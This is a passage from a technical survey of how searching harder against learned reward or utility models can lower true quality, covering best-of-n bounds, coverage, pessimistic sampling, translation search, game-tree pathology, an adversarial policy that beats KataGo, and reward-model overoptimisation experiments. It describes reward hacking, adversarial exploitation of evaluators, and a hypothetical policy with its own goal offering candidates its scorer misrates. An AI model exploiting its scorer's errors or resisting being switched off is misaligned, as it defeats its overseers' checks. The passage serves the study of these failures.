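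They also offer a rule of thumb, which is to keep at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the candidates, where r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, that means stopping at roughly the top half. With 0.99 it means the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures come from cases with thick-tailed errors and don't carry over to other kinds, so developers can't judge from the correlation alone how hard they can safely search. The half-noise scorer has a correlation of 0.71, so following the rule would mean not selecting at all, yet every increase in n in the table helped. For the rare-error scorer, it would mean stopping at about the top third, but V kept rising until the search kept one candidate in 140.

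### Errors that depend on the true value

Most of these results assume that V and X are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. They point to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowered true quality. Independent light-tailed errors should not cause that. They prefer the explanation that the features that produce high errors also make answers worse, although they can't rule out heavy-tailed errors that their measurements missed.

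Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence. For V and X that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, they find that when the planner keeps candidates with U above a high threshold m,

average V ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

For the half-noise scorer, a and b are 1 and c is 0, so the fraction is one half, as before. As long as V varies more than X, the fraction is positive and more search always helps. When X varies more, the fraction can be negative. For example, if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, V drops by a quarter of a point for every point gained in U. But such a scorer is already negatively correlated with V on ordinary candidates, so even a modest test would reveal this.

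Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence does not change the kind of outcome when both V and X are light-tailed. Their proof covers only the jointly normal case, and Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to the wider claim in a footnote. In it, V is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and there is no error elsewhere. The error averages zero at every value of V and is never heavy-tailed.

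A candidate can reach a U of 10 by really being worth 10, which happens less than once in 10²³ draws, or by being an ordinary candidate with a huge error, which happens about once in two million. A hard search therefore finds almost only ordinary candidates with huge errors. The footnote gives the limit of V as 0, but it works out as 1, because candidates near the top of the noisy range need a slightly smaller error to reach the same U. With either limit, extra search eventually stops improving V. A V of 1 is worth about 2.7 bits when candidates are ranked by V.

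When the errors depend on V, searching harder can also make outcomes much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of V, but have heavier tails for worse outcomes. As the search gets harder, the average V of the selected candidates falls without limit. In a heavy-tailed example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors tend to accompany low values of V, and a hard search drives V to its minimum. Oddly, V falls faster in this example when the errors have a lighter tail, so it matters which candidates have the large errors as well as how large the errors can get.

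El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has been showing. The measure used to choose between versions of the system had only one number wrong, which made it badly underestimate this effect. Across 100,000 versions, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. The highest true score was 56,539. They describe this result as suggestive rather than compelling because the model of the user is very simple.

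### What the utility function leaves out

A learned utility model can also lack a term for something people care about. This error behaves differently from noise because an agent with limited resources can raise its score by taking resources away from whatever the model leaves out.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a world with several features. People want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the agent's utility function counts only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the agent settles on a final state, every feature it ignores will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could reduce an ignored feature a little further and use the freed resources to increase a feature that its utility function counts.

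One of their examples is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and V is the sum of the four. No feature can go below zero, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. In one version, U includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, so V is 16 and U is 2. As the agent shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, V rises to its maximum of 20, with every feature at 5. U is only 10 at that point, so the agent continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. U has then risen to 14.1, and V has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

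U and V rise together over the first part of this path, so data from that period would make U look like a good guide. Random error plays no part, and more data on the same two features would not help. The missing term does not weaken the agent as measured by U, since the agent still moves every resource it controls and reaches the highest possible U.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete utility function eventually pushes V below any level you choose. Some ignored feature must be able to fall far enough, and a condition called compactness must hold. Roughly, compactness means that, whatever level of utility you choose, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level.

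The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. He considers a world with two non-negative features, x and y, where V is x + y and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The agent maximises only x, and ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. V therefore ends at about 4.25, which is a fall from 6 if both features started at 3, but a rise from 4 if both started at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the agent does harm. The theorem guarantees harm only if y can fall low enough, and here y can't go below zero.

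The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If we squash V to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of outcomes, compactness fails, although the agent makes exactly the same mistake as before.

Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance, the condition that at least one ignored feature is currently above its minimum and that every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, an agent that keeps maximising its incomplete utility function will eventually leave people worse off than when it started. Actual Balance is easier to believe and depends only on how people rank outcomes, but it is stricter than it needs to be. In the website example, losing well-being alone could leave V as high as 17.3, above the starting 16, so Actual Balance does not hold. V still ends below 16 because the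 agent also gives up diversity.

All these results describe where the agent ends up, but not how soon V starts to fall, so people may be able to correct U along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that V can keep improving if people regularly replace U with a function that counts whatever matters most at that moment, provided that the agent wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast. This supports Millidge's hope that developers could fix a learned utility function after deployment. Neth objects that developers would have to measure how much every feature matters in every state, and that they settled for an incomplete function because they couldn't do this. He prefers the more modest approach of stopping the agent when people notice things getting worse, and then building a better function. This works only if people can tell that things are getting worse and the agent lets them switch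 it off.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts failures like these by mechanism. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a measure also selects for the noise in it. The half-noise scorer matches the paper's model of this, in which the measure is the goal plus a normally distributed error. An earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives the example of basketball, where height helps but a random seven-foot man would probably not play as well as a star who is 6 feet 3.

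Manheim and Garrabrant's paper treats this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest kind to beat, using Bayesian reasoning. Both are partly right, since the Bayesian correction removes the disappointment but can't recover the value lost to noise. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* denies that the effect is a case of Goodhart's law at all. The table partly supports that view, because V never falls in the half-noise column.

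Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The rare-error scorer is close to one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models of it. V usually equals U up to a score of about 5.7, and U − 10 above that. They also describe a version in which someone fits a simple formula to ordinary cases, where the terms it omits are too small to notice, and selection then moves to cases where those terms are large. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

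In causal Goodhart, the agent's actions break the correlation that made the measure useful. This happens in the recommender simulation, where the system changes the preferences of the user it serves. It also happens on the website if revenue and well-being used to rise together because good content improved both, and the agent then finds a way to raise revenue directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimisation will then produce longer answers that are no better.

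Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own, which exploits someone else's selection on the measure. Such an agent could arrange for the largest errors to fall on the worst outcomes, which is the worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe. A best-of-n planner has no goal apart from U, and it finds errors only because they raise the score. It is therefore not an adversary in this sense, although Millidge calls the planner an adversary of its own scorer.

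The policy that generates the candidates could be an adversary if it had learned a goal of its own and could predict the scorer's mistakes. It could then offer only candidates that serve its goal and that the scorer mistakenly rates highly, so a planner would find nothing better by comparing more of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this as unlikely in its experiments, because the models were too weak to manipulate the scorer on purpose, and warns that its results might not hold for models that can.

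## How accuracy and coverage limit what search can gain

A search can only pick from the options the base policy generates. If good options are extremely rare, even a search with a perfect scorer has to go through a huge number of options to find one. An imperfect scorer limits the search further, by an amount that depends on how accurate the scorer is and how often the base policy generates good options.

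### The ceiling for a perfect scorer

Suppose for now that U equals V. Scores have sub-Gaussian tails if extreme scores become rare at least as fast as they do under a normal distribution, and the scale s plays the part of that distribution's standard deviation. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that no policy can then raise the average score above the base policy's average by more than

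gain ≤ √(2 × s² × KL)

where KL is the policy's KL divergence from the base policy.

The proof is short. By a standard inequality, for any positive number λ,

λ × gain ≤ KL + log(average of e^(λ(U − m)) under the base policy)

where m is the base policy's average score. Sub-Gaussian tails keep the last term at or below λ²s²/2, which is in fact how mathematicians define them. Dividing by λ leaves KL/λ + λs²/2. This is smallest when λ is √(2 × KL)/s, and there it equals the ceiling.

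For best-of-n, the KL limit of log n − (n − 1)/n follows from the distribution of the winner's rank. Let u be the share of the base policy's output that scores below the winner. If outputs never tie, u has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, whereas the same share for a single random draw has density 1. The formula is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over the winner's distribution.

With 1,000 candidates, the KL divergence is about 5.9 and the ceiling on the gain is about 3.4 standard deviations. Best-of-n comes close to this ceiling for a normal distribution, with an actual gain of 3.2 standard deviations. Doubling the ceiling requires four times the KL divergence, or about 50 billion candidates. The ceiling applies to every policy at a given divergence, so a better search algorithm can't exceed it.

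*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows that the best-of-n formula, which several earlier papers treated as exact, can greatly overstate the divergence when outputs repeat. If a model gives one of two equally likely answers and only one is right, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or one bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The search has nothing left to gain once it has found the right answer. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest output is far below 1, which is realistic for long passages of text but not for yes-or-no questions.

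### From the learned score to intended utility

Developers can check the tails of U by sampling, but they can't do this for V, so Mroueh works out what a gain in U implies for V.

Suppose that in best-of-n, U never differs from V by more than ε on any option. The gain in V is then within 2ε of the gain in U, however large n is. If ε is 0.1 and the search raises U by 3.2, it raises V by at least 3.0. But ε has to cover the worst error on any option, including options nobody has sampled. The rare-error scorer from the previous section is right 99.9% of the time but has an ε of 10, so V's gain could be 20 less than U's and still be within the bound.

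For a policy trained against U with a KL penalty, Mroueh assumes that U overestimates V more and more as the policy moves away from the base policy, at a rate of at least δ per unit of KL divergence. The ceiling on the gain in V becomes

√(2 × s² × KL) − δ × KL

Strictly, the two divergences belong to different policies, one optimised for U and the other for V. If they are equal, with s = 1 and δ = 0.5, the ceiling peaks at 1 when KL is 2 and drops below zero once KL passes 8. This gives the familiar curve in which V rises and then falls. However, the fall is built into the assumption, so the result is not evidence of whether real reward models behave this way.

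### When scores have heavier tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend the ceiling to scores whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly like e^(−t^θ). A θ of 2 gives sub-Gaussian tails, 1 gives exponential tails, and values below 1 give heavy tails. They prove that the gain in score from best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), apart from constants. Going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles log n, which multiplies the ceiling by about 1.4 when θ is 2 and by 4 when θ is one half.

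Heavier tails therefore raise the ceiling, which helps the designers only if the tail belongs to V and not to the errors.

Zhang and colleagues also replace the KL limit, which fails when scores are heavy-tailed, with a limit on Rényi divergence. Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, where KL averages its logarithm, so it penalises a policy much more for making rare outputs common. The policy in the previous section that made scores above 1,000 far more common has a KL divergence of only about 0.15, but the average ratio of its probabilities to the base policy's is about 100,000.

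Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence caps the average score for every tail in the family they study, which does not include the heavier power-law tail in the earlier example. The theorem caps only U, the learned score that the policy optimises, so the true reward V could still fall while U stays within its limit. Common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the experiments either made the rewards heavy-tailed or attacked the reward model with unusual strings of tokens. In both cases, a Rényi penalty kept the learned score closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did.

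### Accuracy where it matters

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how much intended utility, V, any search can gain with an inaccurate scorer. In their set-up, an algorithm receives a prompt and draws any number of answers from a base policy. It gets each answer's learned score and probability under the base policy, then returns one answer. Its shortfall is the average V of a better comparison policy minus the average V of its own answers.

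They measure the scorer's fidelity by its mean squared error, the average of (U − V)² over answers drawn from the base policy. They also need to know how often the base policy produces the kind of answer the comparison policy gives. The coverage coefficient, C, measures this:

C = average of (probability under the comparison policy ÷ probability under the base policy)

The average is over the comparison policy's answers, and a high coefficient means poor coverage. C is 100 if that policy gives only answers from the best 1% of the base policy's output, in their usual proportions, and 16 if it gives only those from the best sixteenth.

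Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a shortfall in every case. For any algorithm, and any C from 16 up to the highest value the base policy allows, there is some V, some U with the stated error and some comparison policy with a coefficient of at most C for which

shortfall ≥ ¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.1, so the mean squared error is 0.01. The shortfall is then at least 0.1 when C is 16 and at least 0.25 when C is 100.

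For example, suppose a base policy produces 100 kinds of answer equally often. The true utility V is 1 for one kind and 0 for the other 99, while the learned utility U is 0 for all of them. U's root-mean-square error is only 0.1, yet U doesn't distinguish the good kind from the rest. A policy that always gives the good kind has a coverage coefficient C of 100 and an average V of 1. Any algorithm, however many candidates it draws, must give at least one kind no more than 1% of the time. If that is the good kind, the algorithm's average V is at most 0.01, a shortfall of at least 0.99.

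The general proof also uses a scorer that gives every answer the same score. If the algorithm moves far from the base policy, Huang and colleagues choose a V for which the base policy does better. If the algorithm stays close, they choose a V that is high for rare answers the algorithm seldom picks.

When V lies between 0 and 1, a scorer with a root-mean-square error of ε can be completely wrong about a share ε² of the base policy's output, and that share may contain all the best answers. The guarantee therefore stops applying at about the best 1% of answers (6.6 bits of selection) when the error is 0.1, and at about the best one in 10,000 (13.3 bits) when it is 0.01. Each halving of the error allows two more bits of selection.

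This is close to the claim in Millidge's fourth step that the fidelity of the utility model limits usable optimisation power. But the limit here is on the gain that can be guaranteed for a given error, and a particular scorer may do much better. The half-noise scorer in the previous section had errors as large as the differences in V, and V still rose with every increase in n.

### Why best-of-n eventually gets worse

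Best-of-n can only return an answer it has sampled, so it returns any given answer at most n times as often as the base policy does. As n grows, this limit rises, and an error that affects one answer in a thousand can determine almost every choice.

For V between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, Huang and colleagues show that once n is large enough the shortfall is at most

C × log(1/ε)/n + √(n × ε²)

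The first part shrinks as the search becomes more likely to find a good answer. The second grows as the search encounters more of the scorer's errors. The shortfall can grow this way in the worst case, since for each n there is a problem with a modest C in which the shortfall is about as large as the second part. Even with the ideal n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). Reducing the error by a factor of a thousand would therefore reduce this shortfall by a factor of a hundred, compared with a factor of a thousand for the best possible algorithm.

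Average V can fall as the number of candidates grows. Suppose 10% of a base policy's answers are sound, with both U and V at 0.9. Another 1% are decoys, with a U of 1 and a V of 0. The rest have a U and V of 0. The root-mean-square error is again 0.1. Best-of-n reaches its highest average V, 0.65, with 23 candidates. The average drops to 0.33 with 100 candidates and below 0.01 with 500, because best-of-n then almost always selects a decoy.

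V doesn't always follow this pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that as optimisation gets stronger, V can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall from the start. This list is complete only under the paper's assumptions, since V under the rare-error scorer rose, fell and rose again.

### An algorithm that does not keep getting worse

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that they call inference-time pessimism. It draws N candidates and calculates a threshold, λ, from their scores. It then goes through the candidates, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, and returns the first one it accepts. With enough candidates, the probability of returning an answer is close to

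base probability × max(U − λ, 0)/β

The designer chooses β, which sets how cautious the algorithm is, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula as the best policy under one kind of Rényi limit.

In the decoy example, the theory suggests a β of about ε/√C, or 0.03, which gives a threshold of 0.62. The algorithm then returns a sound answer 88% of the time and a decoy 12% of the time, for an average V of 0.79. Drawing more candidates brings the algorithm closer to these proportions, so V settles near that average. Best-of-n has no such stopping point because raising n both widens the search and strengthens the preference for high scores.

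The protection depends on β. If β is 0.001, the algorithm returns only decoys. The ideal β depends on the scorer's error and on C, and developers may know neither. Huang and colleagues prove that with the ideal β and enough candidates, the shortfall is at most a constant times √(C × mean squared error). Apart from the constant, no algorithm has a better guarantee. V can still fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

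### The test on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where V is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They drew about 20,000 answers to each problem from several small language models and scored them with four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the base policy for two of the language models, with a budget of 8,192 candidates.

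| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-n | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 candidates gave lower accuracy than picking one at random, and pessimism prevented this loss. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did about as well as pessimism or better, and it did clearly better for Mistral-7B with ARMO-RM. The comparison favours pessimism because the researchers picked the best β for each task but kept n at 8,192. When they also tuned n, the two methods performed about equally.

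They think this is because answers are graded only as right or wrong. A policy that samples from the correct answers in their usual proportions makes each one more likely by the same factor. Their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then close to optimal. They expect a bigger difference when graders also judge the quality of the reasoning.

Huang and colleagues also plotted the scores for one problem. ARMO-RM made some errors, but it scored at least one right answer above every wrong one, so a long enough search would always end on a right answer. They concede that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in such cases.

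Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, say that the method is too conservative in practice because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not they are likely to fool the reward model. They ran best-of-n on GSM8K with OASST and a small Llama model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. When they penalised each answer's score according to how unfamiliar the answer was to the reward model's internal layers, accuracy with 512 candidates rose to 81.1%.

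That penalty uses information that an algorithm in Huang and colleagues' set-up doesn't have, so a planner with access to its scorer's internals may be able to avoid some of the worst cases. The penalty didn't remove the problem, though. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks unlike the ones Yu and colleagues used to train the penalty, accuracy still fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0%, compared with a fall from 17.3% to 1.7% without the penalty.

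### Counting wins instead of measuring utility

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question the use of squared error. Doubling every score changes the squared error but doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons between answers, so there may be no true numerical V to compare the models' scores with.

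Suppose success is measured by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is better than a random draw from the base policy, and fidelity by how often U and V disagree about which of two random answers is better. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n then provably has the best possible worst-case guarantee, apart from a logarithmic factor. Too large an n can still do harm, because the part of the bound that comes from scoring errors grows with n.

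They also give a simpler remedy, picking at random from the top 1/M of the candidates, whose guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of candidates grows. In the decoy example, picking from the top tenth gives an average V of 0.81, but picking from the top hundredth gives only decoys, so the designer has to choose M as carefully as β.

Win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally as losses, so it suits a chatbot better than an agent whose mistakes vary enormously in severity. Developers also can't use accuracy on random pairs to predict which scorer will remain reliable under a hard search. The rare-error scorer orders random pairs far better than the half-noise scorer, but its choice from 1,000 candidates would beat a random draw only about 74% of the time, compared with about 97% for the half-noise scorer.

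### Changing the scorer or the base policy

All these limits are relative to a base policy. Suppose good options make up a quarter of what a planner's base policy proposes, instead of one in a hundred. C drops from 100 to 4, and if the utility model's root-mean-square error stays at 0.1, √(C × mean squared error) drops from 1 to 0.2. The planner has become more reliable even though its utility model hasn't improved. Millidge's conclusion mentions only the fidelity and generalisation of the utility model, but the base policy matters just as much in these theorems.

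Huang and colleagues analyse one choice at a time, but the coefficient can grow quickly over a series of decisions. If good behaviour requires ten independent choices, each with a C of 4, the coefficient for the whole sequence is 4¹⁰, or about a million. A scorer that judges only complete sequences would then need a root-mean-square error well below 0.001 for the guarantee to be useful. Scoring each step separately avoids this, but it requires a way to judge how good each step is.

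The limits also assume that U stays fixed. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies what happens when developers can buy new labels and use them to correct the learned reward. The shortfall again depends on accuracy and coverage, but the error shrinks as labels accumulate. The method labels answers across the range between what a policy optimised for the learned reward would produce and what one optimised for the true reward would. This supports Millidge's view that better data can repair a utility model, as long as the labels cover the answers a stronger search would select.

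These results don't limit how well an agent scores on its own learned utility, U. In the decoy example with 500 candidates, the average U is above 0.99 while V is close to zero. They also don't limit the agent's effects on the world. A V of zero could represent a blank page or a command that deletes a hospital's records, and the theorems apply equally to both.

Best-of-n with 1,000 candidates also restricts behaviour, because it can make any output at most 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base policy. A destructive plan that the base policy produces once in a billion draws will therefore come up at most once in a million choices. This protection depends on the base policy and n, and is the same whether or not the utility model is accurate.

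## What happens when real systems search harder against a learned evaluator

The theorems don't show whether a longer search helps or harms in practice. To find out, researchers hold an evaluator fixed, increase the amount of search and measure the quality of the output. Some of this work is decades older than chatbots, and the results are mixed.

### Searching every possible translation

A neural translation model gives a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and a translation program searches for the most probable one. Here U is the model's probability and V is the quality of the translation. There are too many possible translations to list, so programs normally use beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the few most probable partial ones at each step.

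Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search all possible translations. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so a program can abandon a partial translation once it scores below the best complete one it has found. They ran this exact search on 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German model. BLEU, the quality score in the table, measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one.

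| Search | BLEU | Missed the top-scoring translation | Returned a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1 partial translation | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Keep 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty. A larger, highly tuned model still scored the empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences. When the researchers banned very short outputs, exact search tended to return translations only slightly longer than the minimum.

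Translation quality starts to fall long before the search is exhaustive. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, shows that BLEU, a measure of translation quality, peaks when the program keeps ten partial translations, then falls as translations get too short. Translation programs worked because their search was weak, and they depended on what Stahlberg and Byrne call "just the right amount of beam search errors".

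This result supports Millidge's second step less than it seems to, because the scorer measured a text's probability, which reflects how often the text occurs, not how good it is. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfectly trained model can give a blank output the highest probability. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, which must share almost all of the probability. If one training example in a trillion is one of ten stock bad outputs, each of those ten will be far more probable than any single good abstract. Random sampling from the model would produce a bad output once in a trillion draws, but a search for the most probable text would always return one.

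In exact searches on LLaMA-7B, an open language model, the most probable response was blank for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%.

Correcting for length repaired most of the damage. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations as long as the human one, on about half of their test sentences, it scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences. Yoshida and colleagues similarly found that the most probable translation of a given length was nearly always fluent if that length was sufficient. In practice, though, the right length isn't known in advance, and the common remedy of dividing the score by the length raised exact search to only 36.4 BLEU. A thorough search can therefore be useful once people have found and fixed the flaw it exploits, but after a partial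 fix it may be no better than a weak search.

### Looking further ahead in games

Minimax, the classic search method for game programs, plays out possible moves to a fixed depth and scores the positions it reaches. It then works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, showed that in an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes a program's decisions "more and more random".

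For example, suppose a move wins against all ten of the opponent's replies, and the evaluator has a 10% chance of misjudging any position. If the program scores the position straight after the move, it wrongly sees a loss one time in ten. If it looks one step further, it assumes the opponent will choose the reply that scores worst for the program, so one misjudged reply is enough to make the winning move look lost. If the errors are independent, this happens 65% of the time. A move that loses to only one of the ten replies looks lost 96% of the time, so the program now learns very little from a verdict of "lost".

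The calculation depends on the errors being independent. If the evaluator tends to misjudge all ten positions together, the chance of wrongly seeing a loss stays near 10%. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) identified three factors behind the effect, which is strongest when players have many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions differ a lot in value, and the evaluator can give only a few distinct scores. They found it in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game kalah, but it was not widespread in real games. Zuckerman notes that in popular games such as chess and checkers, programs that searched deeper almost always played better.

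Chess programs benefit from deeper search partly because looking ahead gives them new information. The rules are exact, so a deeper search reaches positions that would follow from a move, and some of these are finished games that need no estimate. Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested this by running one program with two evaluators. Deeper search made play worse when the evaluator recognised wins only at the end of the game, but not when it recognised them earlier. Best-of-n lacks this benefit because drawing more candidates provides no new information about any of them.

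More search can hurt even when the evaluator is perfect. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, study a method that averages the scores of the positions it samples after each move. They prove that in an artificial game where every wrong move loses, this average can become a worse guide as the search grows. The proof requires an exploration constant so high that the search explores almost evenly, regardless of which moves look promising. For a search of 1,000 positions, the constant would have to be about 8,500. The planner causes the decline in this case, so a decline under heavier search isn't enough to show that the utility model is at fault.

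### A blind spot in Go

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a trained network with tree search. Its search is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, but it defeats KataGo by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

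The opponent won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, 82% when it used a million and 72% when it used ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but extra search clearly helped KataGo overall. Even with about 2,400 times as much search, it still lost most games to a weak player. At ten million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

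Heavier search led the translation program to choose outputs that its scorer overrated. In Go, an opponent had to steer KataGo into positions that its scorer misjudged, and heavier search made this somewhat harder. This difference matters for Millidge's claim that a planner is an adversary of its own scorer, because KataGo's own search had not exposed the flaw, even though it played both sides in its training games. Years of use by Go enthusiasts and professionals had not exposed it either.

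KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new opponents against the improved networks. One of these opponents won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The researchers also built a Go program that used a vision transformer, to test whether KataGo's original network design caused the weakness. A new opponent won 78% of games against this program at the same number of visits, again by capturing rings of stones.

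### Measuring the peak

None of these cases gives a general curve of V against search. Measuring one would take a very large number of human judgements, because the effects are small and researchers need many measurements at each level of search. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this problem by using another model's judgements in place of people's.

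Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. For a wide range of instructions, it compared pairs of answers, producing 100,000 labels. The researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. In the terms used here, the proxy is U and the gold model is V.

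They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gain in V = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in V = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b are positive and depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a measures how fast V improves at first, and b measures how strongly further optimisation works against it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with 60,000. It predicted those results well, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

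The best-of-n formula gives the limit of useful search directly. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so V peaks where

d = a/(2b)

and the gain there is a²/(4b). That is half of what the search would have gained if V had kept rising at its initial rate. V returns to its starting level when d reaches a/b, twice the distance to the peak.

Suppose that V peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 candidates, or 7 bits of selection by U's ranking. Doubling d quadruples the divergence to 16, so V would fall back to the base policy's level only at about 24 million candidates. Best-of-n increases the divergence so slowly that a developer could sample many more candidates than the best number and still do better than with no search.

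By the same arithmetic, the position of the peak is very sensitive to b. Halving b would move the peak from 150 candidates to 24 million, but would only double the gain there. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = a/b − 1, so raising a/b from 2 to 2.5 increases the distance to the peak by about 65%. This formula can't be right very close to the base policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

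### What moved the peak

As the proxies grew, b shrank smoothly, while a stayed nearly constant under reinforcement learning. The ratio a/b therefore rose, which moved the peak outwards, so larger, more accurate proxies supported more search before V began to fall. This result is the closest thing to a direct measurement of Millidge's fourth step.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced the decline, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, while training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would perform equally well under search, even if one had more parameters and the other more data. If that holds generally,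 developers could use held-out error to estimate how far they can safely search, but the rare-error scorer shows why it need not hold.

The size of the language model mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger model did not exploit the proxy more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

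Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, and it peaked at a higher gold score. A given divergence therefore can't serve as a safety limit for both methods. Penalising divergence during training did not help. The penalty made the gold score stop changing earlier, much as stopping training early would, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

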